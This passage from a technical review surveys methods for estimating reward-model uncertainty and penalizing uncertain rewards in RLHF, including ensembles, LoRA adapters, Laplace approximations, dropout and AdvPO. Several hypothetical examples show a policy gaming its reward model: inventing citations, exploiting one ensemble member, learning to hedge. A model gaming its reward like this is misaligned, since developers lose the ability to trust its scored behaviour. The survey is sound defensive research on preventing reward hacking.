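Splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread but saves a pair only a quarter of its training compute. Splitting with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%, though this figure is an extrapolation, since the latest split tested was 62.5% of the way through training. It is probably too low, because the formula gives a loss of only 85.7% for two copies that never separate, when the actual loss must be 100%.

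Copies that split off late stayed close to their parent. The correlation between the parent's final weights and the copy's was 0.37–0.58 after the earliest split and 0.94–0.97 after the latest. An ensemble made by varying a finished model therefore contains only models close to a single solution. Larger models may lose somewhat less spread, since the share retained after the latest split rose from 25% at 2.7 million parameters to 38% at 170 million, but each size had only one parent and one independent comparison model.

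LoRA pairs had a quarter to half the spread of full-parameter copies from the same checkpoint. Raising the adapters' rank, which adds parameters, improved the individual members but increased the spread in some models and reduced it in others. The comparison also changed the optimizer's settings, so the adapters' limited capacity may not explain the whole gap.

One remedy is to reward members for disagreeing. UP-RLHF, a later method for reward models, trains its LoRA members to be diverse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a diversity term on full-parameter copies that split late, rewarding each copy for predictions that differed from its parent's. At full strength, the term raised the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 across four model sizes. Ensemble loss is the average member loss minus the spread, so the extra spread helps only if it exceeds any rise in average member loss. Higher member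 loss cancelled 93–106% of the added spread, and at one size the ensemble became slightly worse.

This is probably because the parent already predicts about as well as its training allows, so most changes to its predictions make them worse. A copy can earn the diversity reward by making new errors, and the resulting disagreement mostly reflects those errors rather than existing gaps in knowledge. A developer who adds a diversity reward to a reward ensemble should therefore check each member's accuracy, because a larger spread alone could be misleading.

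### Better results in classification

Mühlematter and colleagues found the opposite. On a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions, their LoRA members disagreed on the label more often than fully fine-tuned members did. The LoRA ensemble was also more accurate (88.0% against 85.8%) and had a lower calibration error (3.7% against 10.5%).

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that these full fine-tunes all start from one pretrained backbone, whereas their reference models share no training. That explains why LoRA looks better against the weaker baseline, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, because their LoRA pairs also had less spread than full-parameter copies from the same checkpoint. The task may matter more, since their adapters continued the parent's task while the image classifiers had to learn a new one. Reward modelling is also a new task for a language model, so LoRA reward ensembles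 could be more diverse than the next-token results suggest.

The classification results are less favourable to ensembling than they first appear, though. Mühlematter and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 could recognize photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, using the confidence of the average prediction:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned network | 76.4% |
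| 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 74.8% |
| One network with a LoRA adapter | 85.9% |
| 16 LoRA adapters | 89.9% |

Most of the improvement came from using LoRA at all, and only four points came from having 16 members. The test also didn't use disagreement among members. An ensemble that varied only the last layer was less accurate on CIFAR-100 than a single network (73.4% against 76.6%). Mühlematter and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble's small number of trainable parameters.

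### Whether rescaling can restore the spread

As with a distilled student, a single multiplier can correct a spread that is too small by the same factor for every response, but it cannot correct a spread that ranks responses in the wrong order. Sharing weights raises ρ, which reduces the variance between members, σ²(1 − ρ). A single multiplier therefore works only if 1 − ρ shrinks by the same factor for every response.

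The experiments on splitting and adapters report only average spreads, so they can't show whether it does. Evidence on reward models is limited. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which heads on a shared backbone improved calibration but the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Ahmed and colleagues suggest the study's summarization task may be the reason.

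Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a learned simulator that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot, feeding each prediction back in to produce the next. The ensemble's members are five small heads on one network, and 89% of each member's parameters are shared. Over 100 steps, the members' disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly understated their size. Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps for the errors to fall within one standard deviation as often as they should.

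No constant can correct a factor that grows like this, so Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length, using nine recorded episodes and testing on the tenth. About the right share of errors then fell within one standard deviation, but over 100 steps only 84% fell within two, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. The remaining errors were larger than the rescaled spread implied, and a cautious system most needs to anticipate large errors. On episodes that newly trained models had not seen, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 cases.

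Part of the growth came from designing the simulator to feed the members' average prediction back to all of them. A reward model that scores a finished response has no such loop. RLHF could still cause a similar problem as the policy changes, in which case developers would have to refit the multiplier during training, using new labels or a full ensemble.

Sharing weights was probably only part of the problem. Five separately trained simulators had an error-to-spread ratio 1.8 to 2 times better, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and their spread was still too small.

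Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, describe a case in which the ranking itself fails. Their three predictors share one frozen image encoder and forecast how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. In familiar conditions, disagreement ranked the one-step errors moderately well, with a correlation of 0.56. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which does not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%. Multiplying the spread would not have fixed the ranking, and it would have added to the needless uncertainty under the new lighting.

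A simple classifier could often detect the slippery floor from the frozen encoder's output (AUROC 0.77), so the encoder was not the main obstacle. The predictors made little use of this information. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, the prediction error barely changed, even on the slippery floor. In training, the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so learning from its past motion would have done little to improve the predictions. Separately pretrained members might well have learned the same shortcut from the same data, so this failure can't be attributed to shared weights alone.

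Khan and Šiljak recommend checking that a model's output depends on the information it is supposed to be uncertain about. For a reward ensemble, a developer could replace real citations with invented ones and see whether any member's score changes. If no score changes, the members can't disagree about citations, and adding heads or increasing the multiplier won't help.

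## Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model

Some methods estimate the uncertainty of one reward model without training others. This avoids most of the compute needed to train an ensemble, but the spread has to come from another source, such as the curvature of the loss, random changes to the network or an extra output, and each source leaves out part of the uncertainty.

### A Bayesian last layer

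The cheapest method treats only the last layer as uncertain. As before, a linear head with weights θ turns the backbone's feature vector z into the score θᵀz. Before training, the weights have a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1/λ. After training, the Laplace approximation describes them with a normal distribution centred on the trained values, whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix

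H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the preference data, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability of the rater's choice, so comparisons with a prediction near 50% count most. The uncertainty of a score is then

u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

This takes one backbone pass and a small matrix calculation. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out w, so new comparisons can be added to H without recomputing the whole sum.

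Suppose there are two features, one for how correct an answer looks and one for how well cited it looks. In 99 comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the first feature only, and in three they differ by 1 in the second only. With λ = 1 and no w, H has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If both trained weights are 1, the results are:

| Features of the response | Score | Uncertainty |
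|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.51 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1.00 |

The first two responses have the same score, but the second score depends on only three comparisons and is five times as uncertain. The absolute sizes of these uncertainties are less reliable because H leaves out w, which is never more than 0.25. Including w would raise the first two uncertainties to at least 0.20 and 0.76. Without w, H also doesn't depend on how the raters voted, so three unanimous comparisons reduce the uncertainty as much as three contradictory ones.

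Suppose a policy learns to invent citations, and the backbone gives responses with real and invented citations the same features, (1, 1). Both responses score 2 with an uncertainty of 0.51, because the formula receives the same input for each. Collecting 99 more comparisons about real citations would lower both uncertainties to 0.14, so the invented citations would look more trustworthy.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. Multiplying the features by ten multiplies both the score and the uncertainty by ten. If a policy exaggerates a feature that the data cover well, a penalty of k · u with k below 10 never outweighs the gain, however extreme the responses become. Normalization inside the backbone limits how large the features can get, but the formula does not.

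AdvPO, a 2024 method, optimizes a policy against a last-layer estimate of this kind. Other methods look for outliers among a reward model's internal features.

### Laplace approximations over LoRA weights

The same approximation can cover the weights of a LoRA adapter. The gradient of the score with respect to the adapter's weights, g, replaces the feature vector z, and the uncertainty becomes √(gᵀH⁻¹g). For a linear head, g is z. Two responses with identical final features can have different gradients, because g also depends on activations in earlier layers. The method can therefore detect some differences that a Bayesian last layer misses, if an earlier layer represents them.

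The main difficulty is the size of H, which would have a trillion entries for an adapter with a million weights, so practical versions simplify it. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, object to how much computation curvature requires and to correcting calibration only after training. Their method learns a distribution over the adapter's weights during training, and this makes training take about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, attach a random on-off switch to each component of the adapter and learn how often each should be on. Their method averages the predictions from ten random settings of the switches, so it saves more in training and storage than in inference.

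Both papers aim for better-calibrated answers to reasoning questions, and neither covers reward models. A well-calibrated average also doesn't guarantee that the spread between samples is informative. All the samples come from one training run, and experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that models from a single run disagree much less than independently trained ones.

### Monte Carlo dropout

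Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units after training, scores the same response several times and takes the standard deviation of the scores as its uncertainty estimate. It needs only one trained network, but if dropout acts throughout that network, T samples take T forward passes, as many as an ensemble of T members.

A linear head shows why the result can be misleading. If each feature is switched off with probability p and the remaining ones are scaled up by 1/(1 − p), the variance of the score is

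p/(1 − p) · Σ θᵢ²zᵢ²

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. At a dropout rate of 2%, the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the earlier example both have a standard deviation of 0.14, although one score is based on 99 comparisons and the other on three. More data would change the standard deviation only by changing θ.

Dropout in deeper layers is harder to analyse, but *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) found a similar pattern in small experiments. The authors expected dropout to behave like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, but dropout's uncertainty was more uniform across inputs.

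Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use dropout for a different purpose. They argue that reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good responses, and that a policy can learn to exploit those differences. For one of their prompts, which was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, the public reward model Skywork V1 scored singles champion Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and doubles champion Robert Farah at −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8.

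To remedy this, they replace the scores with a few levels. For each response, they run four passes at a dropout rate of 2% to get a standard deviation for its score. They treat the scores as normally distributed and calculate the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a chosen margin. They then group responses so that this probability is above a threshold for every pair in a group, and use the group's rank as the reward.

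They tested this on questions with several correct answers. "Separated" is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scored clearly higher, and "tied" is the share of pairs of equally good answers with nearly equal scores.

| Reward model | Separated, original | Separated, grouped | Tied, original | Tied, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
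| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Grouping also helped in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, 20% of the reward model's training pairs favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the original scores hedged more and more and solved fewer tasks, while one trained on the grouped scores kept most of its performance. With the four public reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never made them significantly worse. Each setting had only three runs, though, and one failed run with Skywork V2 lowered the average on a mathematics test from 51.6% to 33.4%. Training took about 15% longer with grouping.

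The uncertainty estimates probably contributed little to these gains. For Skywork, two responses could share a group only if the probability that their scores differed by less than 10 points met an 80% threshold. If two scores are 7 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 2, that probability is 86%, so the responses can share a group. If each standard deviation is 4, it drops to 70% and they can't. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the method less likely to treat two responses as equal. Responses more than 10 points apart can never share a group, however uncertain their scores, because the probability is always below 50%.

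Viswanathan and colleagues also report that more dropout samples did not improve performance, and that averaging four dropout scores was no better than the original score. Most of the benefit may come from ignoring small differences. Grouping with a fixed margin and no dropout would test this, but the main experiments did not include that baseline. Viswanathan and colleagues note that reward models are usually trained without dropout, in which case the spread is not an exact estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

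### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, called an epistemic index, along with the prompt and response. Each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function, and the variance of the reward across random index values measures uncertainty. Training minimizes the usual preference loss averaged over the index and, as with the small heads described earlier, keeps the weights near their random starting values.

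The definition allows many designs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tests a simple one, in which the index selects one of ten small heads on the frozen backbone of Gemini Nano. Like other shared-backbone ensembles, it can't detect anything that the backbone doesn't represent.

They used it to choose which comparisons to send to a simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. For each prompt, the system generated 100 responses, picked a head at random and took the response that head scored highest. It then picked heads at random until one scored a different response highest, and sent the two responses to the simulated rater to compare. This procedure, double Thompson sampling, concentrates comparisons on responses that might be the best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the quality that random pairs reached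 after 30,000.

Choosing the pair with the most uncertain preference worked well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this method uses comparisons to resolve uncertainties that don't help find the best response, such as how bad a poor answer is.

They also tested the estimates by having the model predict several labels jointly. Suppose half the heads give a response a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%. A single model that predicts 50% is just as good for one label. For two raters judging the same pair, the single model gives a 25% chance that both choose the first response, while the heads give (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%. If the uncertainty is epistemic, as the heads' disagreement implies, the two raters will tend to agree, and the heads' joint prediction will score better. In the experiment, the ten heads and a single head predicted individual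 labels about equally well, but the ten heads were much better at joint predictions. This is good evidence that their disagreement was informative on ordinary responses, but the policy only chose among 100 samples, so it never moved far from the original model.

### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

The reward model URM, from Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, has a head that outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. It learns from numerical ratings R by minimizing

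(R − μ)²/(2s²) + ½ · ln s²

This loss is the same as the earlier normal-distribution student's, except that the targets are ratings instead of members' scores, so training fits s² to the spread of the ratings around the prediction. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, the best mean is 3 and the best variance is 4. Ten thousand more ratings with the same split would leave that variance at 4, because it is aleatoric. For a response unlike any in the training set, the loss doesn't determine s².

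Lou and colleagues therefore add an ensemble of three URMs, called URME, and use the largest gap between two members' scores as the epistemic uncertainty. Both this gap and the variance from a single URM were higher on arithmetic problems, which they used as unfamiliar inputs, than on ordinary inputs. The variance head can respond to unfamiliar inputs, although its training doesn't ensure that it will.

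The training method also affects the variance. In another version of URM, the head draws a random score from its predicted distribution and minimizes the squared error. The average loss is then (R − μ)² + s², so training pushes the variance s² toward zero. Lou and colleagues therefore used the other version in their uncertainty experiments, although this one did better on RewardBench (92.9% against 91.7%).

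Training a policy with DPO on all the pairs ranked by a single URM made the policy worse, but training on only the half with the lowest variance made it better than one trained with a reward model designed for that policy. The variance doesn't have to be epistemic for this filtering to help, because low variance could also mark pairs on which raters would agree, and those pairs are cleaner training data.

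*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of uncertainty into one model. Random features for each response represent noise in the preferences, and random last-layer weights represent lack of knowledge. The paper reports less overoptimization than with strong baselines. But the model also forces most features and weights toward zero to discourage shortcuts such as length, so the improvement may not come from the uncertainty estimates.

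### Criticism of evidential methods

Evidential methods train one classifier to output a distribution, often a Dirichlet, over its own predictions. Unlike the Dirichlet students described earlier, most of these classifiers learn from ordinary labels rather than from an ensemble.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, identify problems with the uniqueness of the solution and the convergence of such training. The Dirichlets with parameters (1, 1) and (10, 10) illustrate the first problem. Both predict 50%, so a single label is equally likely under either, and a loss based on that likelihood is the same for both. Another common loss averages −log p over the Dirichlet. It is 1.00 nats for the first distribution and 0.72 for the second, so minimizing it favours the more confident one, whatever the amount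 of data. An added regularization term then largely determines how uncertain the model appears. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative, not absolute.

Shen, Wornell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the epistemic uncertainty these methods learn should vanish with infinite data but does not. They think the methods are better understood as detectors of unusual inputs, and argue that the methods succeed on practical tasks despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

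An evidential model can still be useful for ranking inputs by how unusual they are, even if its uncertainty values can't be trusted. The earlier Dirichlet student of Nemani and colleagues may be a similar case, since its uncertainty estimates could be used to identify unfamiliar film reviews when its teacher's disagreement could not. A reward penalty, however, needs more than a ranking. To get faithful estimates, Shen and colleagues propose adding uncertainty about the model itself, which brings back some of the computation that a single network was meant to save.

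### Predicting the variance of an infinite ensemble

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, train one network to predict how much an infinitely large ensemble would disagree, without training any members. The method relies on a theory of very wide neural networks. In that theory, a function Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are to the network: it is large when a training step on one changes the output for the other a lot. If the members differ only in their random starting weights, and those weights follow a suitable distribution, their variance at input x after training is

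Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Θ(X, x)

X stands for all the training inputs. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the part that training removes. If there is only one training input and Θ(x, x) = 1 for every x, an input with similarity 0.9 to the training input has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and an input with similarity 0.2 has a variance of 0.96.

Inverting Θ(X, X) takes too much computation for a large dataset. But a wide network trained by ordinary regression, with each training input labelled by its similarity to x, would output the second term at x. In the example, the network learns the value 0.9 at the training input and outputs 0.81 at x. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.19 again.

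This would require a new network for every x, so Zanger and colleagues train one network g(x, c) that also receives a comparison input c. It learns to predict the similarity between x and c, and the estimated variance for a new input x is Θ(x, x) − g(x, x). The comparison inputs can be the training data, altered copies of it or unlabelled data from elsewhere.

They trained classifiers on one of four sets of small images and tested whether they could recognize images from the other sets or distorted images as unfamiliar:

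| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.7% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3% |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0% |
| Similarity distillation, training images only | 96.6% |
| The same, with altered copies | 98.2% |
| The same, with unlabelled test-type images | 98.6% |

When used as an exploration bonus in a 3D maze, the estimate was also the only method tested that led to the goal in every run of all three versions.

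The derivation doesn't fully explain these results. To save computation, Zanger and colleagues calculate similarity from only the last layer's features. The variance formula would then give zero for every input once the training features span the feature space. The useful signal must therefore come partly from how g generalizes, which the formula doesn't describe.

Zanger and colleagues did not test reward models, which fit the theory less well because they start from pretrained weights. One advantage for RLHF is that the method could use the policy's own responses as comparison inputs, without needing human labels or ensemble scores to set their targets.

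### Comparing the methods on preference data

*RewardUQ* compares four of these designs under the same conditions:

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest backbone tested |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer heads on a frozen backbone | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion |
| Dropout on a DPO model | 20 random masks before the final layer | 4 billion |
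| Bayesian linear head | The matrix H | 32 billion |

The DPO model has no reward head, so its reward is the one its policy implies. Each method started from either Qwen3, a general language model, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on RewardBench.

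Each method gives a score r and an uncertainty u, from which the researchers form the interval r ± βu. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If W is the share of correct predictions, and CT and CF are the shares of all predictions that are confident and correct or confident and wrong, the main measure is

ranking score = CT/(W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF/((1 − W) + 0.2W)

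The score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes it in wrong ones, but it also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time, and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones, scores 0.37. An equally accurate model that has no uncertainty estimate and is confident about everything scores 0.40. A high ranking score is therefore weak evidence of useful uncertainty.

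Two calibration measures partly compensate for this. The first is the expected calibration error of the predicted preference probabilities. The second is how far the upper bound on a probability falls below the observed frequency. Very wide intervals would easily do well on the second measure, but the ranking score would penalize them. For each method, the researchers chose the settings with the highest ranking score among those with errors below 0.05 on the first measure and 0.01 on the second.

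The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both designs with a frozen backbone did much better when they started from Skywork. When they started from the general Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the DPO model, both of which can adjust the backbone's features to the task. This matters in practice because most earlier studies started from general models.

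Larger backbones gave diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors mostly below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds. The exception was the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose bound error rose sharply.

Starting from Skywork also has a drawback. A Bayesian head computes its uncertainty from the comparisons used to train the head, so it treats features learned from the earlier 26 million pairs as certain. The estimate therefore doesn't account for any shortcuts the backbone learned from those pairs.

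*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to study the estimates separately from the many settings that affect policy training. Like the tests of distilled students, it can't show which method remains reliable when training pushes a policy toward responses with high scores and low reported uncertainty.

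## Penalizing uncertain rewards during optimization

An uncertainty estimate protects a policy only if it changes the reward the policy trains on. Conservative optimization, also called pessimism, does this by lowering uncertain rewards.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores of M members into one reward. They are the mean, the minimum over members, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the variance divides by M. Suppose five members score two responses:

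| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4, 3.5, 0.5, 3, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

B wins under the mean, and A wins under the other two rules. With the variance penalty, however, B would win at any λ below about 0.29.

If the policy finds a version of B that exploits the first member and raises that member's score from 4 to 9, the mean rises to 3.5 and the minimum stays at 0.5. The penalized score falls to −0.85, because the inflated score increases the variance penalty more than the mean. The minimum has the opposite weakness, since a single member can give a good response a low combined score by underrating it. No rule helps when all five members overrate B.

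The variance penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains several models to predict how the environment will respond and lowers the reward where those predictions are uncertain. RLHF with a fixed preference dataset is similar, but the uncertainty is in the reward rather than the environment, because adding a token to a text has a known result. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) later showed why ensemble members must learn independently. If they all train toward a target computed from the whole ensemble, their spread can stop reflecting uncertainty, and a supposedly pessimistic estimate can become optimistic.

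### One formula for all three

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single problem. Let p be the distribution of the members' scores for a response. An imagined adversary replaces p with another distribution Q in order to make the reward look bad, but pays β times the KL divergence between them:

effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice multiplies the weight of each score by exp(−r/β) and divides by Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] so that the weights sum to one. Then log(Q/p) = −r/β − log Z, and β times the divergence equals −E_Q[r] − β · log Z. The two E_Q[r] terms cancel, which leaves

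effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

A large β keeps the adversary from changing the weights, so the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), plus smaller terms that vanish if the scores are normally distributed.

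For response B, the formula and its approximation give:

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | −6.00 |

Response A stays between 1.98 and 2.00 throughout. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives B a score of −6, which no reweighting of the members could produce, since none of them scored B below 0.5. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small.

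They also propose using the policy's KL coefficient as β, which would remove λ as a separate setting. The resulting λ can be far from the value used in practice. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with λ = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but a factor of 500 is a lot to compensate for, and I would not expect the formula's value to work untested.

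The same paper derives an opposite rule, +β · log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian treatment of the policy. Under this rule, uncertainty raises the reward, and B would score 3.13 at β = 1. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require pessimism. The argument for pessimism is that optimization leads the policy to the reward model's errors, and the errors it finds are mostly overestimates.

### Offsets that look like disagreement

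*Poolwise* (2026) points out that the offset the Bradley–Terry model leaves free for each prompt also has no effect on pairwise accuracy or ranking, so the usual tests of a reward model can't detect it. But differences between the members' offsets still count as disagreement in the variance.

A member's offset is the same for every response to the prompt, but it still affects which response gets the larger penalty. Suppose one member scores responses C and D at 0.5 and −0.5, and another scores them at −0.5 and 0.5. The members' preferences are balanced, and each response has a variance of 0.25. If the first member's offset rises by 3, C's scores become 3.5 and −0.5, with a variance of 4, and D's become 2.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 1. With λ = 0.5, D now scores 1.5 points higher than C after the penalty. Taking the minimum is no better, because it copies the scores of the member with the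 lower offset.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured the effect with ten reward models trained in the same way, whose scores lie on a scale from 1 to 20:

| Test set | Mean variance of the preferred response's score | Mean variance of the gap to the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
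| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If scores vary about as much for rejected responses as for preferred ones, then 72% of the variance on chat and 99% on reasoning is common to both responses. This shared variance contains no information about which response is better.

One remedy is to centre each member's scores by subtracting that member's average over several responses to the same prompt. In the example, this restores a variance of 0.25 for both C and D. The two remedies described earlier also work. One is the training term of Eisenstein and colleagues, and the other is to take the variance of score gaps, such as the gap between a response and a reference response. Reward models trained on numerical ratings largely avoid the problem, because the ratings fix the level of the scores.

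### The experiments of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences, which labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human raters disagree. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each of the five ensemble members had 44 million in the main experiments.

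With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum reward, or its mean reward with a variance penalty (λ = 0.5), showed no overoptimization, while optimizing the mean alone did when the labels were noisy. These gains were measured at 12,500 samples per prompt, when the gold reward from a single model can be well past its peak, so a developer who stops earlier would gain less from an ensemble.

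With PPO and no KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and its policy then improved much less. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, because it suggests that penalizing disagreement within the ensemble lets developers use a smaller KL penalty and improve the policy more.

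Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance across ensemble members during PPO with noisy labels. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean reward, but only by about 20% with λ = 0.1. Performance was similar over a range of λ values, and adding a fifth member to a four-member ensemble helped little.

Most of the PPO comparisons used one random seed, and other experiments are less favourable to penalizing uncertainty. In the mathematics audit described earlier, no rule that used the spread chose detectably better answers than the mean did. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse than the other rules they tried.

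### A penalty from diverse LoRA adapters

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, give a reason why the KL penalty needs help. For one sampled response, that penalty is β · log(π/π₀). A poor response that the policy rarely gives has a small π, so its penalty is weak or even negative, and a reward model that overrates the response can easily outweigh it. Their method, UP-RLHF, adds a second penalty:

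maximize E[r̄ − β₁ · log(π/π₀) − β₂ · u]

Here u is the standard deviation of the scores from five LoRA members.

Ordinary LoRA members were too similar, so the researchers added a diversity term. Each adapter contains a matrix that projects a layer's input onto a few directions. They stacked the five members' matrices and favored a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, this ratio is √k, so it grows as the members use more independent directions.

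However, different weights don't guarantee different scores. The preference loss depends only on the members' average score, so it doesn't push members to agree even where data are plentiful. Some of their disagreement may therefore not reflect a lack of knowledge. Joint training also departs from Ghasemipour and colleagues' recommendation to train members independently.

The diversity term raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model from 71.0% to 72.0%, while a much smaller model's accuracy stayed at 69.7%. It had a clearer effect on the uncertainty, u. With ordinary adapters, u rose quickly early in policy training and then barely distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized policies, whereas with diverse adapters it kept rising.

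On a summarization task with four seeds, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimized, while one trained with the penalty did not. The penalized policy had a higher gold reward despite a lower proxy score. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too conservative toward good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

### The worst reward head for the whole policy

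AdvPO, the method in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, uses the last-layer uncertainty described in the previous section but doesn't penalize each response separately. It considers all the reward heads that are plausible given the training data, and trains the policy against the one that makes the policy as a whole look worst. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as human-written ones. The worst plausible head lowers the policy's average advantage over the references by

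b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The matrix M summarizes the features in the preference data, and b sets how far a plausible head may be from the trained one.

This is less pessimistic than a separate penalty for each response. For example, if b = 1, M is the identity matrix, and the policy gives responses with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often, separate penalties would be 1.41 for each response. The penalty on their average, (1, 0), is 1, because a head that overestimates the second feature's contribution in one response underestimates it in the other. If the reference responses also average (1, 0), the penalty is zero.

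Using reference responses to the same prompts also cancels offsets. This matters because M sums the features of individual responses, not the differences within pairs. A feature that both responses in every pair share would therefore look well covered, even though comparisons contain no information about its weight.

The researchers compared policies in pairs, using GPT-4 and human judges. The tasks were dialogue, from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

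| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
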